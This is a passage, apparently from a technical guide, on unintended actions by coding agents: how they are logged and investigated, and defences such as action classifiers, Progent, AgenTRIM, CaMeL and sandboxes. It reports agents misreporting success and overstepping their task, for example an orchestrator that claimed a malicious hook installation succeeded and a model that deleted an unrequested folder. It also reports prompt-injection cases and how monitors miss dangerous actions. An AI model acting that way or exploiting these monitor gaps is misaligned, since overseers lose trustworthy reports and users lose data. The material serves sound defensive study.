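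The risk persisted to the end in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator changed its decision before the first action, and in 56.5% when it changed its decision afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

Sometimes the harness kept the orchestrator from seeing a safer response. The orchestrator could see one in 65.6% of tasks in OpenCode, 51.3% in Pi and 20.0% in OpenClaw. In one OpenClaw run, the orchestrator told a subagent to install an archive of hooks without reading it. In a later linked session, the same subagent inspected the files, found that the hooks would send data to outside addresses, refused to use them and built a local alternative. The refusal did not change the main session. The orchestrator reported a successful installation, and the malicious hooks stayed in place.

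In another OpenClaw run, one subagent inspected an archive while a second prepared to install it. The inspection result never arrived because of a rate limit. The second subagent installed the archive, and the orchestrator checked only that the files existed.

Mao and colleagues also tried two ways of handling the labels in three harnesses, with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. Verifying that the labels were true raised the end-of-run harm score in all three. A true label identifies the model but doesn't show that someone has given it a risky goal. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, but the harm score still rose slightly in OpenCode and Pi.

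## Detecting unintended actions and finding their cause

When the `release/` directory disappears, the developer has to find out what deleted it before deciding what to fix. A hook, a planted instruction or a misread request could each have caused the deletion, and the developer can tell them apart only if logging was already set up when it happened.

### What to record

Ordinary security logs are not enough. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs Codex internally, notes that such logs show that a process started or a file changed, but leave defenders to work out why the agent did it and what the user wanted. An explanation needs at least these records:

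| Record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| The full context the model received, including tool definitions and text from hooks | What could have influenced the choice |
| Each tool call as the model proposed it | Whether the model asked for the action |
| The same call as the harness ran it, and who or what approved it | Whether anything changed on the way |
| Every hook that fired, with its input, output and exit code | Whether the harness acted by itself |
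| The exact commit of each plugin | Whether the code has changed since it last worked |
| The agent that made the call, and the instruction it had received | Where in a chain of delegation the decision arose |
| Files changed and connections opened, with the process responsible | What the command really did |

A log of the model's output contains only the proposed calls. When the synchronisation script wiped the shared server, the model had written only `rm -r build/`. Someone reading just that log would conclude that the agent had never touched the server. A hook that fires at the start of a session can run before the model has written anything.

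Claude Code can export many of these records, but only if a user or administrator turns the export on. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the export still omits the text of prompts and the arguments of tool calls unless someone enables each of them. These defaults presumably protect privacy, since commands can contain passwords, but they also mean the log may show that the agent ran a shell command without showing which one.

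Anthropic records whether the configuration, a hook or the user made each permission decision, and uses a counter to keep events in order. Niemi points out that every event also includes the user's identity and an identifier for the prompt, so an investigator can collect all the events that followed from one request. If a subagent made a call, the record that hooks receive includes the subagent's identifier and type.

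Claude Code logs separate events for hooks and plugins. According to Elastic's list, the hook event records the duration and the number of successes and failures, and the plugin event records a name, scope and paths. These fields can show that a hook ran but not what it did, so the hook's author should make the script keep its own log. The script won't automatically send that log to the team's collector, because Claude Code does not pass its export settings to the programs it starts. Cline, another coding agent, logs both a hook's execution and its changes to the context.

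### Five questions in order

The investigator should first copy the logs and configuration, because a plugin may update in the background and replace the evidence. The investigator should then find out when the damage happened. After that, the following questions narrow down the cause.

1. Did the model propose the action? Search the calls of the main agent and every subagent for one that could have had this effect. It need not name the lost folder, since `make clean` can delete a folder without naming it.
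2. If no call explains the damage, which hook or plugin ran the command? Look at the hooks that fired just before it and trace each one to a settings file or plugin. If none fits, the agent may be innocent, and a scheduled job or a colleague may have done it.
3. If a call does explain it, did the harness run what the model proposed? A hook can rewrite a call's arguments, so compare the two versions.
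4. Does the reason trace to the user or to outside text? Find where the target or the instruction first appears in the context.
5. Did the agent have a narrower tool that could have done what the user asked? Check which tools the harness offered at that step and whether the agent had already tried them.

Question 4 is the hardest because text that comes before a call did not necessarily cause it. Asking the model why it made the call doesn't help much, since its explanation may be a plausible guess. For better evidence, the investigator replays the saved context ten times with the suspicious text and ten times without it, in a disposable copy of the project. If the model deletes the folder eight times with the text and never without it, the text very probably caused the deletion. This only works if the log contains the whole context.

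OpenAI automates part of this work. When its security software reports that Codex did something unusual, a separate AI agent reads the original request, the tool calls, the approvals and the network decisions. The company's security team then reviews the agent's analysis and separates real incidents from expected behaviour and harmless mistakes. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the analysis is right.

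### Two missing folders

Suppose the developer's agent clears the old build files, and afterwards the shared server's copy of `build/` and the local `release/` folder are missing.

No tool call explains the loss on the server. The log shows that a hook finished a second after `rm -r build/`, and the project's settings show that this hook runs the synchronisation script. The team can end its inquiry into the server at question 2 and has to change the hook.

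The loss of `release/` takes longer to explain. The transcript contains the call `rm -r build/ release/`, and the harness ran it unchanged, so no hook rewrote it. The name `release/` first appears in the folder listing, beside dates from a year ago. The only basis in the context for deleting it is a loose reading of the user's word "old", so the model misread the request. If the name had first appeared in a downloaded text file, with an instruction for agents to delete the folder, the investigator would suspect prompt injection and run the replay.

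At question 5, the investigator finds that the harness had also offered the narrower `clean_build` tool. Withholding `shell` for this job would have saved the folder despite the misreading.

### Comparing versions of the configuration

A team can catch many faults before they cause damage by keeping an inventory of its hooks and plugins and checking it for changes after every update. The inventory should cover the merged set of hooks from all settings files and plugins, and record each hook's event, matcher and handler, along with a hash of any script.

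Comparing the hooks before and after the plugin update in Li and colleagues' test would have shown the three silently added hooks as new entries. This method works without identifying a hook as hostile, which the three scanners failed to do for 19 of 40 malicious packages. But somebody has to read the new entries, and a hook that was faulty from the start won't appear as a change.

Comparing only the text would also miss a guard that stops working because something else changed, as happened to the database guard when its server moved into a plugin. The inventory should list the tools each matcher currently covers, so that it is easy to spot a guard that covered four tools last week and covers none today.

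### Testing tool choice before release

To test how a model chooses between tools, a team can give the agent the same set of requests whenever the team changes the model or a tool's description, and compare the error rates. Comparing files does not reveal how the model will choose. The tests should include canary tools and simulated failures, since many models take more authority only after an error.

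A program can do the scoring without another model. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) used one to score 64 runs of coding agents by comparing the files each agent changed with the list its task allowed. The program also flagged forbidden actions such as commits and dependency changes. For the clean-up request, the list would contain only `build/`, and a run that deleted `release/` would fail however good the agent's report sounded. A check of changed files would not detect an agent that only read a credential.

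Detecting rare errors takes many test calls. If *n* independent test calls produce no error, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 0.2% therefore takes about 1,500 calls without an error. The test requests also have to resemble real ones.

### Following data from tool to tool

A chain of tool calls can send out more data than the user meant to share, even when each call looks harmless. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this data over-exposure in *AgentRaft*. In their example, a user asks an agent to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The agent reads the whole transaction record and also sends the card number and security code.

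Let *T* be the data that the first tool retrieved, *S* the data that the agent sent, *R* the data that the user asked it to send, and *N* the data that the task needed. The over-exposed data is

(*S* ∖ (*R* ∪ *N*)) ∩ *T*.

AgentRaft looks for such leaks before an agent goes into use.

1. It works out which tools can feed one another, by comparing their data types and then asking a model whether each link makes sense.
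2. It lists the paths from a tool that retrieves private data to one that sends data to others.
3. It writes five prompts for each path, each asking the agent to send only certain fields.
4. It runs the prompts and tracks the remaining fields to see whether they reach the last tool.
5. Three models vote on whether each extra field was necessary.

Lin and colleagues tested four agents with 121 functions in total. Of 608 paths, 347 (57%) leaked in at least one run. The leak rate by prompt was 38%. They also report that 65% of the transmitted fields were excessive, but they counted only prompts that produced a leak, so the share across all prompts must be lower.

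The three-model vote was much more precise than a single model. In a sample checked by hand, 97.5% of the fields it flagged were truly excessive, and it found 98.3% of the excessive fields. Single models had a precision of only 78–82% in the office agent. In the same agent, 150 prompts written with the map of tools found 93 of 94 leaking paths, while 150 written without it found 11. However, the 94 seem to be the paths that AgentRaft's own longer run had found, so the total would not include any leak that AgentRaft cannot detect.

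The researchers built all four agents themselves because they could not trace data inside commercial products. They collected 6,675 tools from a marketplace, mainly to choose realistic scenarios. The 57% therefore shows that leaks are easy to produce, but it is weak evidence of how often a particular product leaks. A developer can run the same method on their own agents. A map that covered several agents should also reveal paths such as the one from the file-reading orchestrator to the mail-sending subagent.

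### Classifiers that judge each action

Pre-release tests can't cover everything, so some harnesses also use a model to evaluate actions as they happen. Claude Code does this in auto mode. Since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic allows file reads and edits inside the project without a check. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and delegations. A quick first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. If it flags a call, a second stage reasons about the same input before deciding. The classifier would not have checked the synchronisation script, which a hook started.

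The classifier originally saw only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own text so that it could not persuade the classifier to allow a bad action, and removed tool results because they can contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding both back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that the user had plainly asked for. Without the agent's text and tool results, the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123", it may have found that ID in a search or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work.

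Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Size | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous calls missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous calls missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure here and the least certain. With 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

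In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had authorised. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The request to "clear out the old build files" could lead to the same mistake.

An independent test, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, found a far higher miss rate. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 DevOps scenarios, including the clean-up of build artifacts, and varied how specific and how risky the requests were. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). By the published rates, 51 of the dangerous actions never reached the classifier, probably because auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project. The classifier missed 70% of the rest. Claude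 Opus labelled the actions, with some human checks, so the result depends heavily on what it counted as authorised. Still, the test suggests that vague requests are much harder for auto mode than the 17% miss rate implies.

To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic later inserted one clearly dangerous command into the permission prompts of 1,053 paid testers, and 13.6% of them refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and a clearly dangerous command is an easy case for a classifier. The study is better evidence of the weakness of permission prompts than of how auto mode handles an ambiguous deletion.

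OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases. The second figure falls to 90.2% when deletion and tampering are included, though they say many of the missed cases were not serious. If the sandbox lets Codex write to the project folder, Auto-review does not review `rm -r release/`, because the command stays inside the sandbox.

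### When the command hides its effect

A classifier cannot judge some commands by their text alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes old build output and compiles the program again. Depending on the project's Makefile, the first part of the same command may remove only `build/` or also remove the source code and its history.

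The Caper system first runs each command in a copy of the workspace with no network access. It then gives a model a short report of the files changed, connections attempted and secrets read, along with the files the same process had read beforehand. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested it on 102 tasks in which a seemingly harmless tool also destroys a file, and on 102 matching tasks with the same request and command but a tool that is actually harmless.

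| Approval system | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the model could prevent most of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless commands. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, the gap was smaller, with harm occurring in 14.8% of tasks under auto mode and 6.7% under Caper. The researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as auto mode's classifier, so these are not error rates for the product as Anthropic ships it.

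Caper can't undo an effect that leaves the sandbox, such as a message to an outside service, so it has to cut off or simulate the network. A program could also behave well during the first run and cause harm later. Neither benchmark included an attacker who tried this.

### Twenty unintended calls in 10,000

Even a fairly accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if unintended actions are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 calls are unintended, and the classifier detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises

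20 × 0.80 = 16 true alerts and 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false ones.

Only 16 of about 116 alerts (14%) are real, and four unintended calls get through. In general, if a share *b* of calls is unintended, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of alerts that are real is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The false-alarm rate matters most here because it applies to nearly all the calls. With the same 20 unintended calls, the rates Anthropic measured on its own data would give these results:

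| Classifier | True alerts | False alerts | Missed | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% detection, 1% false alarms | 16 | 100 | 4 | 14% |
| Auto mode, first stage alone | 19 | 848 | 1 | 2% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 17 | 40 | 3 | 29% |

The second stage misses about two more unintended calls but removes some 800 false alarms.

A classifier trained for a different task can raise many more false alarms. In *Parallax* (2026), the strictest setting blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. A model trained to recognise prompt injections caused 14 of these false alarms by treating ordinary emails and file operations as attacks. The default setting, which sent such actions to another evaluator, blocked none of the 50. But a test of 50 actions can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 6%, or about 600 in 10,000 calls.

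Whether 116 alerts are too many depends on what happens to them. If the harness automatically blocks the flagged calls, 100 harmless ones fail, but the agent usually finds another way. Anthropic says a false block leads to a single retry. False blocks are more disruptive in an unattended run, where Claude Code ends the session after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

If a person reviews the alerts instead, at five minutes each, they will spend almost ten hours finding 16 real problems. They may also stop looking carefully. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Reviewing a call after it has run also cannot restore `release/`.

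It therefore makes sense to block automatically and ask a person only when the agent can't continue safely. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's internal use in which Auto-review examined 720 of 10,000 actions and denied seven. The agent found a safer way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

Three interruptions in 10,000 actions is tolerable, but it doesn't show that little went wrong. If 20 of those actions had been unintended, Auto-review would have missed at least 13 of them. To estimate its misses, a team has to check some of the calls that raised no alert. Random sampling is inefficient because if there were four misses among about 9,900 such calls, a sample of 500 would probably contain none. Checking all deletions and messages sent to outsiders would find more of the mistakes that matter.

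## Preventing unintended actions

No single defence would have protected everything in the clean-up example. A shorter tool list might have kept the model from deleting `release/`, but the synchronisation script would still have wiped the shared server, because the harness, not the model, started it. Defences can be applied before the model chooses a tool, when the harness receives the call, when a hook is added to the configuration, or around the action itself.

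### Clearer definitions and shorter tool lists

Writing better tool definitions is the easiest step. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of 35 developers of agent products, reports that many define each tool's purpose and scope so that the agent has fewer ambiguous options. Parkinson and colleagues found that stating each tool's privilege also helps somewhat.

Rewriting a third-party tool's description can remove promotional wording without revealing that the tool is malicious. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) runs each tool in a controlled environment and has a model write a new description from the recorded inputs and outputs. The agents tested chose among six tools that did the same job, one with a manipulative description. After the rewrite, their preference for that tool fell towards one in six, the rate for a random choice. But the tool also secretly copied a system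 file, and the new description of its weather version mentioned only that it retrieved weather information.

The harness can also leave tools off the list. *ToolMenuBench* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) compared six ways of choosing which tools a model sees at each step. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-OSS-120B, attempted 30 tasks involving calendars, email, files and contacts, with 25, 100 or 250 simulated tools. The full study has 26,460 runs. The table covers its main test, which mixes several kinds of misleading tools.

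| Filter | Tools the model sees | Average number | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All of them | 125 | 32.1% | 2.78 | 56,062 |
| Keyword, top 5 | The five that best match the request's wording | 4.8 | 22.1% | 2.56 | 3,200 |
| Keyword, top 10 | The ten that best match it | 9.5 | 22.4% | 2.59 | 5,356 |
| State-aware | Those that can run now | 26.0 | 24.0% | 3.40 | 13,522 |
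| Full causal path | Those that may lie on a route to the goal | 26.2 | 24.0% | 3.40 | 13,697 |
| Causal minimal | Those that can run now and bring the goal closer | 1.0 | 85.7% | 0.53 | 1,125 |

The last method, from *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026), gives each tool a contract that lists what must be true before the tool runs and what becomes true afterwards. A tool that sends email might require a finished draft, so the method hides it from the model until a draft exists. A keyword filter would show the tool from the start if the request contained "send".

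The filter leaves an average of one tool visible, so the model has almost no choice to make. The filter can be this selective because Babu and Iyer wrote the contracts by hand and a simulator tracked the state exactly. The 85.7% therefore measures the benefit of accurate contracts, which real tools rarely have. *Contract2Tool* (2026) tries to derive contracts from tools' schemas, documentation and past runs, but an error in a contract could hide the one tool that the task needs. Even the ideal list didn't always help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 62.2% of the tasks with it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8 completed all of them.

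The keyword filters did worse than no filter. They probably hid the needed tool in many runs, though Babu and Iyer don't report how often. Hiding the tool can't fully explain the result, because state-aware filtering keeps every tool that can run, including the needed one, and did little better.

AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions with planted instructions, gives a clearer measure of how hiding tools affects an agent's ordinary work. In one of its standard defences, a model selects the tools for a task in advance and the harness removes the rest. In tests by Betser and colleagues, this lowered the success rate of attacks from 24.3% to 4.6%, but it also lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 71.1% to 62.8%.

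### Rules for each call

A filter like that either removes a tool completely or allows every use of it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege also has to cover a call's arguments, the data it returns, what a subagent receives, and whether the current step needs the call. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends checking every call against a written policy before it runs, and passing along the identities of both the agent and the requesting user.

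Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that checks calls and their arguments. A rule in its notation looks like this, slightly simplified:

```
allow send_slack_msg when { to = "alice" },
fallback return "Recipient not allowed"
```

A Progent rule names a tool, sets a condition on its arguments and specifies whether a blocked call returns an error to the agent, asks the user or stops the run. Progent checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither.

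Nobody can write such rules for every request, so a model writes them and revises them as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks on a to-do list that Alice emailed.

1. From the request alone, the policy model allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the account and sending Slack messages. These permit new calls, so the update needs approval.
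3. The agent learns that the account is called `alice`. The policy model proposes limiting Slack messages to that recipient, and Progent applies the limit without asking.
4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries, but no rule allows it to send email, and Progent blocks the call.
5. The agent posts the summary to Slack.

The planted instruction might also fool the policy model into proposing a rule for sending email. To guard against this, Progent compares the two policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

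*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, makes this comparison. Anything that adds a permission goes to an approver, which can be a person or a fixed setting.

Shi and colleagues found that 39.9% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. In another benchmark, ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Progent had little effect on ordinary tasks in either benchmark. The approver in these runs accepted every new permission, so the reduction came from the policies that the model wrote, not from the restriction on adding permissions. The first policy, written before the model had read any untrusted text, alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

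When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. But the researchers assumed the reviewer would refuse malicious addresses, so this result is weak evidence of how well review by ordinary users would work.

A model-written policy can still be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that hand-written policies invite errors and that letting a model update them creates a new weak point. The solver partly addresses the second problem by detecting every added permission, but somebody still has to judge whether the addition is justified. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models omitted permissions that a task needed and granted ones it didn't need.

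This could fail without an attacker, as in the clean-up request. The policy model receives the same wording as the agent, and if it also interprets "old" as including `release/`, it will write a rule that permits the deletion. Progent lets an organisation add fixed rules that override the model's, including one that forbids deleting that folder in any task. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as steering a shopping agent towards one legitimate product over another.

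MiniScope, another system, avoids some of this guesswork by using permission hierarchies that online services already publish. For example, permission to manage a calendar includes permission to read it. MiniScope assigns the task the set of permissions that covers it with the lowest total weight. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether there is only one such set. Permission to read every calendar and permission to edit one calendar could each reveal a user's Tuesday meetings, and neither includes the other. Which one counts as the "least" permission then depends on the weights that somebody has assigned.

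### Restricting tools at each step

Betser and colleagues restrict an agent's tools by the kind of step it is taking. Their system, AgenTRIM, labels tools that only read as low-risk (*L*) and tools that change something as high-risk (*H*). If the agent proposes a set of tools *S*, AgenTRIM makes available

- all of *L*, if *S* contains only low-risk tools
- *S* itself, if *S* contains only high-risk tools
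- all of *L*, if *S* contains both.

If an agent proposes reading an email and sending money in the same step, it gets only the reading tools and has to propose the payment again later. A second model then evaluates each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the task's progress but none of the agent's reasoning.

If the agent proposes a payment by itself, the filter lets it through and only the judge can stop it. The judge relies on a summary based partly on tool results, so planted text might reach the judge indirectly.

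On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM lowered attack success from 24.3% to 2.3%. It also raised task completion from 71.1% to 77.1% without attacks and from 60.4% to 69.2% under attack. Part of this gain probably comes from the progress summary, which discourages the agent from repeating the same call. Task completion fell significantly when the researchers removed the summary. Simply repeating the user's request after every tool result gave 78.5% task completion without attacks, but attack success was 11.9%. AgenTRIM roughly doubles the agent's cost and takes about 1.8 times as long.

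Most of the attacks that still succeeded used a reading tool. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time, one planted instruction is to visit a web page. AgenTRIM treats this as low-risk, so it doesn't consult the judge. An organisation could label the web tool high-risk, but when the researchers labelled every tool high-risk, the agent completed substantially fewer tasks.

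The attack success rates of 1.0% with Progent and 2.3% with AgenTRIM don't show which defence is better. Both studies used the same version of GPT-4o, but attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 39.9% of the time in one and 24.3% in the other. GPT-4o is also an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, Shi and colleagues measured a success rate of 6.8% without a defence and 0.5% with Progent, so a defence can prevent fewer attacks when the model already resists more of them.

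### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL operates.

1. A planner model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter, an ordinary piece of software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
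3. When the plan needs a detail from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model, which returns the value.
4. The interpreter tags the value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the security policies.

An instruction planted in the email reaches only the quarantined model. It can change the value that model returns, but it can't add a step to the plan.

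The policies then have to deal with false values. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an agent that sends a message to an address taken from an untrusted email. The policy requires a trusted subject and body, so an instruction planted in the email can't alter them. The address is still tagged "untrusted", but the policy doesn't check that tag, so a false address would apparently pass. A cautious designer would add a rule about recipients.

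According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), this design doesn't work for tasks in which untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions. Alice's to-do list is an example, because a planner can't include the Slack steps without reading her email. Progent can handle the request only by asking someone to approve new permissions. An agent that follows a library's installation instructions has the same difficulty.

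CaMeL doesn't prevent the model's own mistakes either. If the project's folder listing counts as untrusted, the planner can't see the names `build/` and `release/`. It might write a plan that lists the folders, asks the quarantined model which ones hold old build files, and deletes those. If the quarantined model wrongly names `release/`, the interpreter will delete that folder unless a policy forbids it.

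*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents by keeping untrusted data out of the instructions that one agent writes for another. This should prevent the problem seen in the delegation tests described earlier, where a hidden request became more effective once an agent turned it into an assignment. Untrusted data can still determine which of the planned branches runs. If the plan is to publish the package when the tests pass and otherwise report the failure, a forged test result is enough to get the package published. CaMeL applies its policies only at each call, whereas *CaMeLoT* also checks the plan before anything runs.

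Betser and colleagues report that CaMeL completes a much smaller share of tasks than AgenTRIM, and that CaMeL and another system take three to nine times as long as the undefended agent. They took those figures from other papers, which used different models, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Controlling which hooks can run

These defences act on the model's choices and calls, so they do not stop a command that a hook runs by itself. An organisation has to control which hooks get into the configuration.

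In Claude Code, an administrator can allow only centrally managed hooks. According to Anthropic, this blocks hooks from users' own settings, projects and most plugins. This setting would have stopped the hook in the cloned project and the one that arrived with the release-notes plugin's update. Users can't turn off the managed hooks in their own settings.

Plugins that the administrator has forced on for everyone are exempt, so an update to one could presumably still add a hook. The restriction also removes useful hooks, such as a team's own code formatter. If an administrator wrote the synchronisation script, it would keep running.

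A less drastic measure is to approve each new or changed hook separately. The harness could save a hash of every approved hook and block any that no longer match. The hash has to cover the script as well as the configuration, because someone can change the script without changing the line that starts it. The approval screen should show the event, the matcher and the command, so that the developer with the release-notes plugin sees that version 1.1 would run a command at the start of every session.

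The fixed releases of Claude Code and Codex provide verified versions, which ensure that the user gets the reviewed code. This addresses a different risk from hook approval, which gives somebody a reason to review the code.

Limiting what a hook's process can do reduces the damage from a hook that nobody noticed. Claude Code's hook handlers inherit its environment variables, which may include passwords and keys. Administrators can restrict which addresses HTTP hooks contact and which environment variables go into their headers, but command hooks can still read the excluded variables. It is safer to start the agent without secrets it doesn't need and to run hooks in a container or under an account with few permissions. A code formatter, for example, needs to write to the source files but doesn't need network access or the developer's login to the shared server.

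### One hook policy for several products

Hooks can also enforce one safety policy across different companies' agents. Apostolopoulos (2026) argues for this approach in *When the Guardrails Slip*, written for Endor Labs, which sells a product that does this. An organisation that uses Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot would otherwise have to write the same rule in three permission systems. Hooks in all three can intercept similar events, so one policy could stop every agent from reading credential files or changing its own settings.

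His best argument for an independent check comes from a flaw in Claude Code's deny rules. If a command had more than 50 parts, Claude Code stopped checking them individually and asked the user instead. The limit was meant to keep long commands from freezing the interface, but users who relied on their deny rules had no way of knowing about it. An independent check isn't affected by compromises like this in the vendor's own code.

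A hook on Claude Code's shell tool receives the full text of a command, which may have several parts, so whoever writes the hook has to solve the same parsing problem. Apostolopoulos therefore overstates the case when he writes that a hook receives the concrete action, such as a specific `rm` on a specific path. Anthropic calls its own filter for hook commands "best-effort", and most hooks in Claude Code fail open, meaning that the action goes ahead if the hook fails.

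It seems better to enforce an important limit with both a permission rule and a hook than with only one. The permission rule can deny access to `release/`, and the hook can apply the company's common policy as a second check. Apostolopoulos himself says that a hook layer is no substitute for a sandbox. Hooks miss attacks that run before the hooks load, they probably can't stop an attacker who already controls the agent's process, and someone still has to write the policy. When he updated the article in July 2026, Endor Labs' product covered file access but not yet network traffic or tool calls.

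### Limiting the damage

Sandboxes and narrow credentials limit what an agent can do, regardless of what caused the action. If `release/` is read-only inside the sandbox, the agent can't delete the files in it, whether it misread a request, followed a planted instruction or ran a script that avoids the word `rm`. Hooks are restricted too, but only if they run inside the sandbox.

A sandbox has to allow the actions that the task requires. Many sandboxes let a coding agent write anywhere in the project because editing the project is its job, so they don't stop it from changing the wrong folder within the project. A sandbox also can't recall a message that the agent was allowed to send.

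Narrow credentials limit the damage an agent can do on other systems. An agent that deploys to a test server could receive a login that works only there and expires after an hour. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that such credentials need extra infrastructure to manage and can interrupt a task when their scope is too narrow. MCP's documentation recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when needed. This fits the principle of least privilege but gives the user more requests to answer.

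Tool designers can easily make many operations reversible. The deletion tool can move folders to a holding area for 30 days, the email tool can save a draft, and the database tool can take a backup before it changes a table. With a holding area, the developer could have restored `release/` in a minute. But an agent with unrestricted access to the command line can bypass these tools, so the sandbox still has to protect the original files. Disclosure, such as sending a password to a stranger, can't be reversed.

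### Human approval

Approval prompts only work if people read them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those actions may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But approving so many prompts can get users into the habit of approving them without reading.

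In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, described earlier, testers refused fewer of the commands as a session went on, which is more direct evidence that people approve prompts out of habit. Showing fewer prompts should therefore help. With Progent, only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo added a permission and needed approval. But fewer prompts won't be enough, since the testers approved most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session.

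An approval prompt can also misstate what will happen. IT Brew's *Coding assistants can be tricked by malicious symlinks* reports that the security company Wiz showed this for six coding assistants in July 2026. A prompt is more useful when it shows the real effect, such as "deletes 214 files in `release/`, no backup found", than when it repeats the command. The harness can get this information from a trial run in an isolated copy, as Caper does. It makes sense to reserve approval for irreversible actions and let the sandbox and the policy handle the rest.

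The table shows how these defences apply to the three origins of unintended actions. Delegation has a separate column because it can pass any of the three on to another agent.

| Defence | Command from a hook or plugin | Outside text | The model's own mistake | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear definitions, short tool lists | No effect | Leaves fewer tools to misuse | Prevents some wrong choices | Helps in choosing a subagent |
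| Rules for each call (Progent) | No effect | Blocks calls outside the policy | Blocks them unless the policy contains the same mistake | Works if the policy covers every agent |
| Restriction at each step (AgenTRIM) | No effect | Blocks most harmful changes, but few harmful reads | The judge may catch it | Untested |
| Plan fixed in advance (CaMeL) | No effect | Prevents new steps, but not false values | Little effect | Extended version protects instructions to subagents |
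| Managed hooks, hook approval, verified versions | Stops unapproved hooks, but not faulty approved ones | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Sandbox, narrow credentials | Limits damage if hooks run inside the sandbox | Limits damage | Limits damage | Works if each subagent has its own limits |
| Reversible operations | Helps only if the hook uses them | Repairs changes, but not disclosure | Repairs most changes | Same as for a single agent |
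| Human approval | No effect once the hook is installed | Works if the person notices | Works if the person notices | Works if the prompt shows the subagent's action |
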